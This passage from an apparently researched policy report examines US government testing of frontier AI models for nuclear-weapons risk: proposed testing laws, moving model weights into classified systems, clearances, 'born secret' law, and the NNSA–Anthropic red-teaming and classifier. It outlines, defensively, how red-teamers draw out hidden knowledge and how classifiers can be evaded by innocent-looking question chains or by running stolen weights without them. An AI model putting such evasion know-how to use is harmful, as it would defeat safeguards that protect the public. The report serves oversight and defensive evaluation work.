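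The nuclear paragraph may have disappeared from the April card for editorial reasons rather than because the testing had stopped. Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy in February, and the April card was the first it published under that version. The company reorganized its risk reporting around the specific threats in the policy. NNSA specialists could also have examined the models through the Commerce center.

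The uncertainty matters because Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, and it described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. If NNSA stopped testing and no other government specialists took over, Anthropic has released several stronger models that nobody who knows the relevant secrets has checked.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Some members of Congress want to replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create an evaluation program at DOE that would, among other things, offer "standardized and classified testing" of advanced models. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply materials such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up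 a trained model). Anyone who deployed an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill makes participation compulsory, but the bill itself would not stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing a model with alarming test results. DOE would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

By December 2026 there were three newer proposals, all of which would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how far they go:

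- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The choice of department matters for nuclear testing because a DOE program could draw directly on the weapons laboratories, whereas a Commerce regulator could compel access to a model but would still need DOE's people to judge its answers about weapon design. Commerce is better suited to cyber and general-purpose testing because its center already does that work.

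### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing value its flexibility. NIST said the center's agreements could adapt rapidly as AI advances, and an agency can change an agreement faster than Congress can amend a law. Companies may also share more when they trust the testers. They already hand over models without safeguards, and a regulator with the power to block a release might get only what the law requires. In the statement that Nextgov/FCW carried, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". The group also wants the federal government to lead on testing, which would suit companies that fear different rules in every state.

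Mandatory testing also faces a technical objection. A regulator that can block a model needs a defensible threshold, and the results of red-teaming and uplift trials vary too much to make one easy to set. The problem is worse for nuclear risk because the evidence is classified, so a company could lose the right to sell a product without being able to read the full reasons or dispute them.

The main argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary testing misses the developers who most need it. A careful company will probably volunteer, but one that is careless or short of money can decline, and may then take business from rivals that accept a delay. The Federation of American Scientists argues more generally that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026)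 reports that in August lawmakers also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

The present system is also less voluntary than its name suggests. Lawfare calls it a licensing system in practice, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government will sometimes stop a release anyway, companies would benefit from knowing the rules in advance.

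Anthropic's case supports arguments both for and against compulsory testing. Compulsory testing with clear rules could have continued whatever the president thought of the company. But a law that let officials block models would also have given them another way to punish Anthropic, which the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished for its criticism. A good law would therefore need to provide an independent appeal, probably before judges who can see classified evidence.

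It would also need to bind the agencies. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic withdrew its models from NNSA. DOE was the one reviewing the relationship, so a duty on developers alone would not have kept the tests going. The 2025 bill would require DOE to run a program, but Congress would also have to require the department to test every qualifying model, including those from companies the administration dislikes.

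## How a model is brought into a classified environment

A frontier model normally runs on the developer's computers or in a commercial cloud, and testers may not send classified questions there. They can either bring a copy of the model into a classified system or ask only questions that are harmless enough to ask outside one. NNSA tested Claude in a commercial cloud cleared for Top Secret work, while Los Alamos installed an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. There is less public evidence of testers questioning a model outside a classified system and judging its answers inside one.

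### A commercial cloud cleared for Top Secret work

US intelligence agencies formed a partnership with Amazon in 2013 that made classified work in its cloud possible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amazon spent the next several years building secure infrastructure for classified and top secret data, and in 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. So when NNSA wanted to test Claude, much of what it needed already existed. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed the NNSA test was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

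Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's aim as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, while Anthropic describes an assessment of nuclear proliferation risks. Both can be true, because running a model in a top secret cloud for a test also shows that other officials could use it there.

Amazon already sells access to Claude on its ordinary cloud, so putting a copy on its classified cloud does not give the weights to another company. The developer can probably also update a cloud copy more easily than one on a laboratory's own machine. But a cloud cleared for Top Secret work is not automatically cleared for Restricted Data, which has its own access rules and may well be needed to test a model on nuclear topics.

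### NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud

The cloud NNSA announced with AWS on June 30, 2026 allows Restricted Data up to the Secret level. NNSA says the cloud will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites and let them share tools. The stated uses are product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, and data analytics. The cloud will also house NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a program Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Seven of the 26 challenges DOE set for the program focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

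The cloud would suit testing frontier models for danger, because specialists at several laboratories could question the same copy of a model and compare findings. NNSA did not list such testing among the cloud's uses, and it named no commercial model that would run there. Biden had directed NNSA in a 2024 memorandum to prepare computer systems for this kind of testing, but Trump rescinded the memorandum 25 days before the announcement.

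If the newly announced cloud was the first with enterprise-wide authorization for Secret/Restricted Data, the 2024 tests of Claude ran in a cloud without it. NNSA may have approved Restricted Data for that one project, or the testers may have had to leave it out of their questions, which would have limited the tests considerably. Even the new cloud could not host a test that drew on Top Secret intelligence about a foreign weapons program.

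### Model weights on a laboratory supercomputer

In January 2025 OpenAI promised Los Alamos "o1 or another o-series model", and it later chose o3. In May an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote for Vox after visiting in January 2026. Weights are a very large set of files, and carrying them by hand avoids sending them over a network where someone might intercept them.

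According to Vox, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and in August 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that they could use it for weapons research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3, but dated the move only to "earlier this year". If Vox has the order right, the laboratory installed the model on an open machine and then moved the whole machine, rather than bringing the model into a system that was already classified.

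That cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado. Partly because of this, Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both.

A local copy gives the government the most control over a test. Its specialists can ask anything their clearances allow without the company seeing the questions. If the contract permits, they can also fine-tune the model to find out what someone who stole it could do with it. But they need time on a very large computer, and they would have to compete for it with weapons scientists. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming.

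No public evidence shows that anyone has used the copy on Venado to test o3 for nuclear danger. The stated uses include studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The latter might involve testing AI models, but it could just as easily mean ordinary biodefence research.

### Questions asked outside, answers judged inside

Testers can also leave the model where it is. They question it over an ordinary connection, carry the answers into a classified system and compare them there with what the government knows. This lets them test the latest product with its current safeguards, web search and other tools, and the developer does not have to hand over any weights. Moving information into a more secret system is also generally easier than moving it out.

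The closest documented example is the work on Anthropic's nuclear classifier. NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. They then repeated the cycle. Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations or see NNSA's secrets. But this is only a partial precedent, because NNSA was checking a classifier rather than looking for dangerous knowledge in Claude.

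The main weakness of this method is that testers cannot ask directly about a secret step. Even harmless questions, read together, may reveal what the testers are looking for. A dangerous answer would also be a problem, because the company's servers would hold a copy. If the answer counted as Restricted Data, officials might have to treat those servers as the site of a leak, even though the company's own model wrote the text.

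According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the lab set up its own instance of ChatGPT for everyday work in a separate part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive unclassified questions. Testers could use a similar arrangement to keep their questions off the public service, but they could not ask classified questions there.

### From choosing a version to releasing the results

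The table shows how a model moves into a classified system. The right-hand column describes how agencies generally handle classified computing, but NNSA may have done some of these things differently.

| Step | Documented | Inferred from general practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a version and its safeguards | NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Los Alamos installed o3 | The developer and the agency agree on which safeguards to remove |
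| Transfer the model | An OpenAI representative brought o3 to Los Alamos with armed security | Security staff scan the files for malicious code and check that nobody has altered them |
| Approve the system | NNSA's 2026 cloud has authorization for Secret/Restricted Data | An official accepts the remaining risks in writing, and staff review the model's software separately |
| Connect tools and data | Los Alamos users reach the model from their desktop computers, without the internet | Staff copy in approved programs and documents |
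| Keep logs | No public details | The system records questions and answers, and staff treat the records as classified |
| Release output | NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear warning signs | A trained reviewer checks each document before it leaves |

The choice of version can determine the result. The first tests used Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of its family, although Anthropic released the larger Claude 3 Opus on the same day in March 2024. The tests therefore did not cover the company's most capable model, unless NNSA also ran unreported tests of Opus.

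It is also not public whether NNSA's copies of Claude still had their refusal training. If they did, a harmless answer could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Developers also run some safeguards, such as classifiers, as separate programs, which a laboratory cannot test if it receives only the weights.

Government customers may want fewer refusals for their own reasons. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, using records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model adapted for such a customer could be useful for testing capability, but it would be poor evidence about the safeguards in the public version.

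#### Tools and data

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks by searching the web, running programs and checking the results. On an isolated network, an agent cannot look up a paper online or download software, so a test there could underestimate how much the same model would help someone with internet access. Testers can copy in programs and a collection of public documents, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

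Connecting a model to secret data causes the opposite error, because the tester could mistake a secret the model looked up for one it worked out. A weapons scientist may want the model to read the laboratory's records, but a tester should keep it away from them because a terrorist would not have them. According to Vox, the model on Venado has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. It probably does not have access to everything, since Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes rather than on an accessible network. A tester who borrowed a copy the laboratory had set up for weapons research would still need to disconnect the data first.

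#### Logs and output

Developers normally learn from red-teaming by reading the transcripts. This is difficult after a classified test because the testers' questions may be as sensitive as the model's answers, and a redacted transcript might not contain enough to explain the problem. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA instead wrote its list of warning signs for Anthropic. The list was enough to build a classifier, but engineers cannot learn from such a list exactly how a model went wrong.

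Los Alamos has separate offices for classification, countersubversion and cyber assurance. *Protecting knowledge* (Gibson and Lunn, 2026) describes them as helping to protect documents, software, databases and equipment. Their staff would presumably have a say in approving a model and releasing its output. Even the laboratory's public announcement about o3 carries an "LA-UR" number, which Los Alamos assigns to material approved for unlimited release.

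### The age of the tested version

These steps take time, and developers keep releasing new models. The table shows the known dates. It includes o3 to show how long installation can take, although Los Alamos used it for research rather than risk testing.

| Model | Public release | In a classified environment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | NNSA red-teaming from April 2024 | About 1 month |
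| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | In an NNSA pilot reported in November 2024 and due to run through February 2025 | At most 5 months to the start of the pilot's work, if it had begun by the report; 8 months to its planned end |
| o3 | April 2025 | At Los Alamos in May 2025; reported on a classified network on August 28 | About 4 months to the report |

One month is quick, which suggests that a cloud can work well once the arrangements are in place, but the test still began after the model's public release. Some of the lag is also obscured by the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", because Anthropic released an improved model under the same name in October 2024, and it is not public which of the two NNSA tested. In February 2025, when the pilot was due to end, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

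Los Alamos had a similar problem with o3. The laboratory called it OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model on August 28, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. The lag probably matters little to a scientist who finds the older model useful, but more to a tester who wants to know what the public can get now.

A developer can release several versions of a model in eight months. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with Opus 4.6 and 4.8 in between. If testers find a danger in an old version, the developer has good reason to look for it in the new one. Finding no danger in the old version is less useful, because the new one may be able to do things the old one could not.

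NNSA may have become faster since 2025, but Anthropic has not given dates for the tests of each Claude model. A developer could reduce the lag by delivering a near-final version before release. NNSA could then run automated tests on every version and save its human red-teamers for larger changes.

### Protecting the weights

Every copy of a model in a classified system is another copy that someone could steal. RAND, a research organization, warned in 2024 that if models rapidly became more capable, companies would need to start investing in the security of their weights immediately. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argued that keeping weights from foreign adversaries "would require a level of security never seen before", and opened with the secrecy of wartime Los Alamos. Isolated networks and armed guards are better at stopping outsiders than people with authorized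 access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

CSIS raises security concerns about partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories. Isolated networks can still be breached, and the unclassified systems around them are easier to enter. An attacker trying to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear work. The government could then mistake commercial spying for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly. CSIS notes that the prospect of stronger retaliation might deter some attackers, but it also makes a misunderstanding more dangerous.

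Attackers may also bypass the laboratories and target a less secure partner. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. This concern applies more to a shared cloud than to weights carried in briefcases to an isolated supercomputer, although even the latter depends on the company that supplied the weights.

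CSIS sets these risks against substantial benefits. AI models could help simulations reveal problems in the nuclear stockpile early and could detect cyber intrusions as they happen. But these benefits come from using models for research and defence rather than from testing them for danger.

The security risks of a test are smaller than those of a research partnership. Testers need one copy of the model for a limited time, and they have no reason to send laboratory data to the developer or train a model on that data. If the model is already public, the test seems clearly worth the risk of an extra copy, since the company's own internet-connected systems are probably easier to attack than an isolated one. The decision is harder for an unreleased model without safeguards, because that version is the most useful to both testers and thieves.

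CSIS recommends treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that they receive federal threat intelligence and rapid help after an attack. It also wants the most sensitive data to stay within the laboratories. A simpler additional precaution would be for a laboratory to delete the weights when it finishes testing. The developer would have to make this a term of the contract, because it cannot remotely erase a model from an isolated machine. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories, it did not say what would happen to the weights afterwards.

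## Clearances and what testers may tell the developer

Once a model is running on a classified system, the laboratory needs people who are allowed to question it and a way to tell the developer what they found. Most of the developer's engineers have no clearance for nuclear-weapons information, so they cannot take part in the questioning or hear the full results.

### Who may see what

A clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. Most agencies grant Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances. DOE also grants two of its own, called L and Q, because it controls Restricted Data and the nuclear materials used in weapons. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2020), a guide for the department's headquarters, sets out the highest level that each clearance opens:

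| Clearance | Restricted Data | Formerly Restricted Data | Other classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Top Secret | Top Secret | Top Secret |
| Top Secret | None | Top Secret | Top Secret |
| L | Confidential | Secret | Secret |
| Secret | None | Secret | Secret |
| Confidential | None | Confidential | Confidential |

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It generally concerns the use of nuclear weapons, while Restricted Data mostly concerns their design (Aftergood, 2012, *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*). An intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance might therefore be allowed to read how the armed forces would use a weapon but not how it works inside.

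That gap is fairly easy to close. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the department can grant a Q without a new investigation to someone who holds a Top Secret clearance and whose last investigation is less than five years old. An L is not enough for most nuclear testing, because even Secret Restricted Data requires a Q. So anyone using Restricted Data in NNSA's new Secret/Restricted Data cloud would probably need a Q.

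Some intelligence is restricted to compartments, which are smaller groups of people within the cleared population. The agency that owns the information sets the conditions for access. The Department of Energy lists a polygraph test and having no foreign-born relatives as two common conditions. A tester comparing a model's answers with intelligence about a foreign weapons program would probably need such access, as would many participants in a joint exercise with the NSA.

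Even a Q clearance does not entitle its holder to look through classified material at will. The sponsor of an application must explain in writing which duties require access and at what level. The headquarters guide gives an example of a justification that officials will reject: the applicant is a rocket scientist and needs a Q to do her job. A laboratory that wanted to clear a talented red-teamer would likewise have to specify which classified information the testing involves.

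### Clearing a company

According to the guide, an AI company must have a facility clearance from DOE and a contract that requires cleared workers before its employees can apply for clearances. The manager responsible for the contract and the company's security officer need clearances that match the work. DOE can exempt other top managers from the clearance requirement if they will not see anything classified.

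A voluntary testing agreement may not include a contract of this kind. A developer with classified Pentagon work could instead have its staff cleared for that work and then ask DOE to recognize the clearances. Anthropic, the only company known to need this option, may have lost it when it was designated a supply-chain risk.

The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, to see whether a foreign investor or government could direct the company or get access to its secrets. Contractors complained about the latest version of the standard form at a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security. One question covers any agreements with foreign persons, and answering it can take a company months, according to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days. A developer with foreign investors,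 customers and data-centre partners would have a long form to fill in and would probably have to update it often.

A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises also needs approved rooms and computers. Industry representatives told the committee that accrediting facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. A Pentagon official estimated that a company could need 48 months to be ready for compartmented intelligence work, even after the government had defined what it wanted. He called that "just not acceptable by any measure", according to the NISPPAC (2026) transcript. These figures come from the defence industry, and DOE may be faster.

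Congress created a pilot program that lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own. The program could eventually help a small AI company or an outside evaluator. For now, the cheapest arrangement is probably for a few cleared employees to work at a national laboratory and leave their notes there.

The costs are considerable for both sides. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations and oversees most cleared contractors, spent more than $160 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026) by GAO, the congressional watchdog. It conducted over 4,600 security reviews and recorded over 800 violations. One Air Force pilot program cut the processing time for access to compartments by 60–80% and recovered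 about $100 million a year in work lost to delays. The Pentagon official described the waste as "people reading a newspaper" at the government's expense while they waited.

### Waiting times and model releases

DOE clears people faster than the Pentagon's system does. According to figures DOE gave NISPPAC, a Top Secret or Q application took about 4 days to start, 108 to investigate and 29 to decide in October to December 2025. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) gives DCSA's figures for industry in the same quarter. ClearanceJobs later reported that by September 2026 DCSA had begun counting all cases instead of the fastest 90%, so the last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others.

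| Applicants | Top Secret or Q | Secret or L | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE contractors, October–December 2025 | 141 days | 93 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defence industry, October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defence industry, reported September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |

DOE seems to be faster mostly at the final decision, which its own security offices make. In the September figures, DCSA took an average of 126 days to decide a Top Secret case, longer than the 97 days it spent investigating. In March it had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level ones awaiting a decision. DOE's times for an L have barely changed. They averaged 96 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

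DOE depends on DCSA for the investigations, however, and DCSA's queue has grown. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the April to June quarter. Investigations had still become faster by then, with the fastest 90% of those for the most sensitive positions taking 60 days, down from 157.

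All these numbers are approximate. GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies that cover more than 90% of the cleared workforce and found much of it incomplete, inaccurate or both, ClearanceJobs reported. In separate work, GAO found that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process and that Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

Developers release frontier models much faster than the government grants new clearances. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Someone who applied for a Q clearance that month would have received it in April 2026 if it took the 141 days that DOE reported. Opus 4.6 appeared in February and Mythos Preview in April. At the 243-day average for defence contractors, the clearance would have come in July, the same month Opus 5 was released.

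The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the government clears each person once, not once per model. DOE has replaced scheduled reinvestigations with continuous automated checks, and it opens a new investigation only when something comes up that it cannot resolve. A standing team at NNSA can therefore test one model after another without waiting for new clearances. The delay affects a developer that wants to send its own specialist in a new model's tools, or an agency that suddenly needs twice as many testers.

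Many federal employees and contractors start work after a preliminary decision instead of waiting for the final one. The Performance Accountability Council puts the share at about 80%, although its data are incomplete. This probably helps little with nuclear testing, because permission to start a job doesn't include access to Restricted Data.

### The shortage of testers

The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, and AI companies recruit many of their researchers from abroad. A company may therefore be unable to send the people who know a model best. Naturalized citizens can hold a Q clearance, but a rule against foreign-born relatives would keep many of them out of a compartment. Even for unclassified visits, the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters* requires the weapons laboratories to do a background review before they admit visitors from countries the government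 considers sensitive.

The Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. But people who know they are ineligible do not apply, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI researchers the government could clear.

DOE has plenty of people with the right clearance. It reported 2,741 initial Top Secret-level decisions for contractor employees in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1,860 in the first. But it is short of cleared people who also know how to draw out a model's abilities. No public count of them exists, but the two skills come from different careers. A weapons physicist may ask a question once, get a refusal or a muddled reply, and conclude that the model does not know the answer. An experienced red-teamer would rephrase the question, split it into smaller tasks, give the model tools and run it fifty times, but might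 not recognize a reply that was accurate enough to be dangerous.

Pairing physicists with AI engineers is the obvious remedy, but both need Q clearances to discuss the answers freely. Teaching cleared physicists to prompt is probably quicker than clearing AI engineers and teaching them weapon design. The physicists would still need regular help from the developer, because the best way to get results from a model can change with each release. OpenAI has researchers with clearances who could help, but it has not said whether they are cleared at the Q level.

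### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether that person ever saw a secret document, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

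The main test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer with no access to classified documents, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”* recounts that the government conceded the information was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction.

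The case ended without a final ruling on the law. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published similar information. The government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. The main precedent is therefore a trial judge's temporary order, which other courts do not have to follow.

Language models can combine scattered public facts into an explanation, much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat such an answer as a communication of Restricted Data, even if every fact in it was public. If a company keeps the weights and can filter the output, they think perhaps only the answers are secret. If it publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve the information, the weights themselves may have been secret since training, and the company could not recall them.

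On this view, the Act covers a secret that a model derives from public sources, even if the developer never trained the model on secrets.

A person is criminally liable only if they communicate the data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the harm its article could do. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same to an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models. That would perversely punish the companies that are most open about the danger.

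The strongest argument on the other side is constitutional. An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". They think the First Amendment probably protects the text people produce with language models but probably does not protect model weights, and they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Their analysis is about AI research in general, and the government would have a better case for suppressing a working weapon design.

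A correct and specific account of a secret design feature is probably Restricted Data, whether a person or a model wrote it. The law is much less clear about answers that are vague, or right in outline but wrong in the details. The definition contains no exception for mistakes, but a court would probably hesitate to punish a company for publishing incorrect physics. Without a court ruling, testers have good reason to treat any plausible answer as secret until a trained reviewer has looked at it.

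The law is also awkward for developers, because only the government can tell them whether a model has crossed the legal line. Zhang and Henderson say that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller ones have no clear procedure. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on evaluating models. They also ask whether restricting information makes sense if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. It may then be more useful to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

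### Why testers cannot simply mark the answers

Suppose a model offers four explanations of a difficult step in weapon design, and only one is right. An engineer without a clearance can read all four and still not know the secret. If a tester points to the correct one, the engineer learns the secret, even though the tester has added no technical information. Saying that an answer is wrong also helps, because it leaves fewer possibilities. For this reason, DOE's "no comment" policy bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of classified information that has appeared in public.

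Test scores can also reveal secrets. If a model produced 1,000 candidate answers and one was right, its developer could find that one with ten yes-or-no replies, provided each reply showed which half of the remaining answers contained it. Developers are unlikely to try this deliberately, but one that saw detailed scores for successive versions of its model could build up a similar record by accident, and somebody could steal it.

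The developer may therefore learn that its model has a problem with nuclear weapons but not which answers were dangerous. Its engineers cannot reproduce the failure or test a fix themselves, so they have to send each attempt back to the government while their colleagues are already training the next model. The engineers can make the model refuse a much wider range of questions, but Anthropic warns that an overcautious model might reject legitimate nuclear engineering coursework.

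Even a brief warning from NNSA that a model gives dangerous answers may have legal consequences, because the company would find it harder to claim later that it had no reason to expect harm. This gives the company an incentive to fix the problem, but it might also make a cautious company less willing to ask for the test.

### Ways round the limits

#### Cleared employees

A developer can have a few of its employees cleared to read the transcripts and discuss them with the testers. This is the only arrangement in which anyone at the company can see exactly what went wrong. These employees understand how the company trains its models, so they may recognize a cause of failure that a physicist would miss.

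Those employees cannot explain the problem to their colleagues, though. They can ask for a change in training, but they may be unable to justify it in writing or add the dangerous answers to the company's ordinary tests. A request that is too specific could also reveal what the testers found. Their managers have to trust them, which is difficult if the change is expensive or makes the model worse at something else.

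#### Summaries at a lower classification

The testers can also write a summary of their findings without the Restricted Data. A summary containing other classified information could go to staff with ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearances, and an unclassified one could go to the whole engineering team. Anthropic appears to have received such a summary for Opus 4.6.

From a summary, the company can learn how serious the problem is and perhaps whether it is getting worse, but the summary usually cannot include the example an engineer would need to find the cause. Writing it also takes time, because a reviewer has to check that the remaining details do not reveal the secret when read together. Reviewers have good reason to be cautious, since they may well be blamed for a leak but will not be blamed for leaving out a useful sentence.

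#### Warning signs

Specialists can instead describe what a worrying conversation looks like, as NNSA did in the list used to build Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Engineers without clearances can work from such a list.

The list describes suspicious requests, so a company can use it to block a conversation without finding out whether the model would have answered correctly. The knowledge stays in the model, and someone who steals the weights can run them without the classifier. The list can also miss an approach its writers didn't anticipate, or a series of questions that each look innocent.

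A developer would do best to combine these methods. Warning signs are the most practical help for the large team that builds safeguards, and a few employees with Q clearances could check whether those safeguards address what the testers found. These employees could not tell their colleagues everything, but they could say when the team was working on the wrong problem.

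## Nuclear testing by the National Nuclear Security Administration

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented nuclear testing of a commercial AI model, mainly because there are few other documented cases. Anthropic has explained how the two organizations built a classifier after a year of red-teaming and has published the classifier's test scores. Neither organization has published what the red-teamers obtained from Claude.

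### The red-teaming of Claude

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program. The work became public that November, when Anthropic told Axios about it. NNSA official Wendin Smith said the aim was to test AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks", so the tests probably covered more than bomb design.

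Most of the method is unknown. NNSA has not said how many people took part, how many conversations they held or whether they gave Claude any software tools. The testers may have only rated Claude's answers, or they may have compared people working with and without it. Outsiders know more about OpenAI's unclassified test of o1 than about this year of work by government specialists.

Axios asked in 2024 whether such partnerships would survive Trump's return to office. This one lasted at least until August 2025, seven months into his second term, when Anthropic announced the classifier and said it was still working with NNSA on evaluations.

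### What the testers may have found

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the work was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic did so.

The classifier is the only visible product of the red-teaming. It may have been built because the testers found something worrying, or as a precaution, since models were improving quickly and it makes sense to have a safeguard ready before one becomes dangerous. Anthropic's explanation was closer to the second.

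Anthropic released new models during the testing. It would presumably have hesitated if NNSA had reported a serious danger that nobody could fix. But the company could have dealt with a problem through its safeguards, and NNSA had no power to stop a release. The public record would therefore look much the same whether the first year's results were reassuring or fairly alarming.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

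The classifier is designed to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built it from NNSA's list of warning signs to classify conversations as they happened. They then refined it through the cycle described earlier, in which NNSA checked the classifier's results on artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, that Anthropic had generated from NNSA's examples.

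FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial prompts. Anthropic says working around the two sides' limits on sharing information was harder than the technical work.

If the year of red-teaming began in April 2024, NNSA and Anthropic built and deployed the classifier in about four months. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Those companies would probably still want NNSA to check it, because people phrase questions differently in different products.

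The classifier's scores say nothing about whether Claude could have answered the questions correctly.

### What the test scores mean

Anthropic reported that in its preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These numbers reveal the mix of prompts, provided they all describe the same set. The only mistakes were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed. If *p* is the concerning share of the set, then the overall error rate is 0.052 × *p*. That has to equal 3.8%, since 96.2% of the labels were right:

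*p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. For a set of exactly 300, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | about 208 | about 11 | about 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | about 81 | about 81 |

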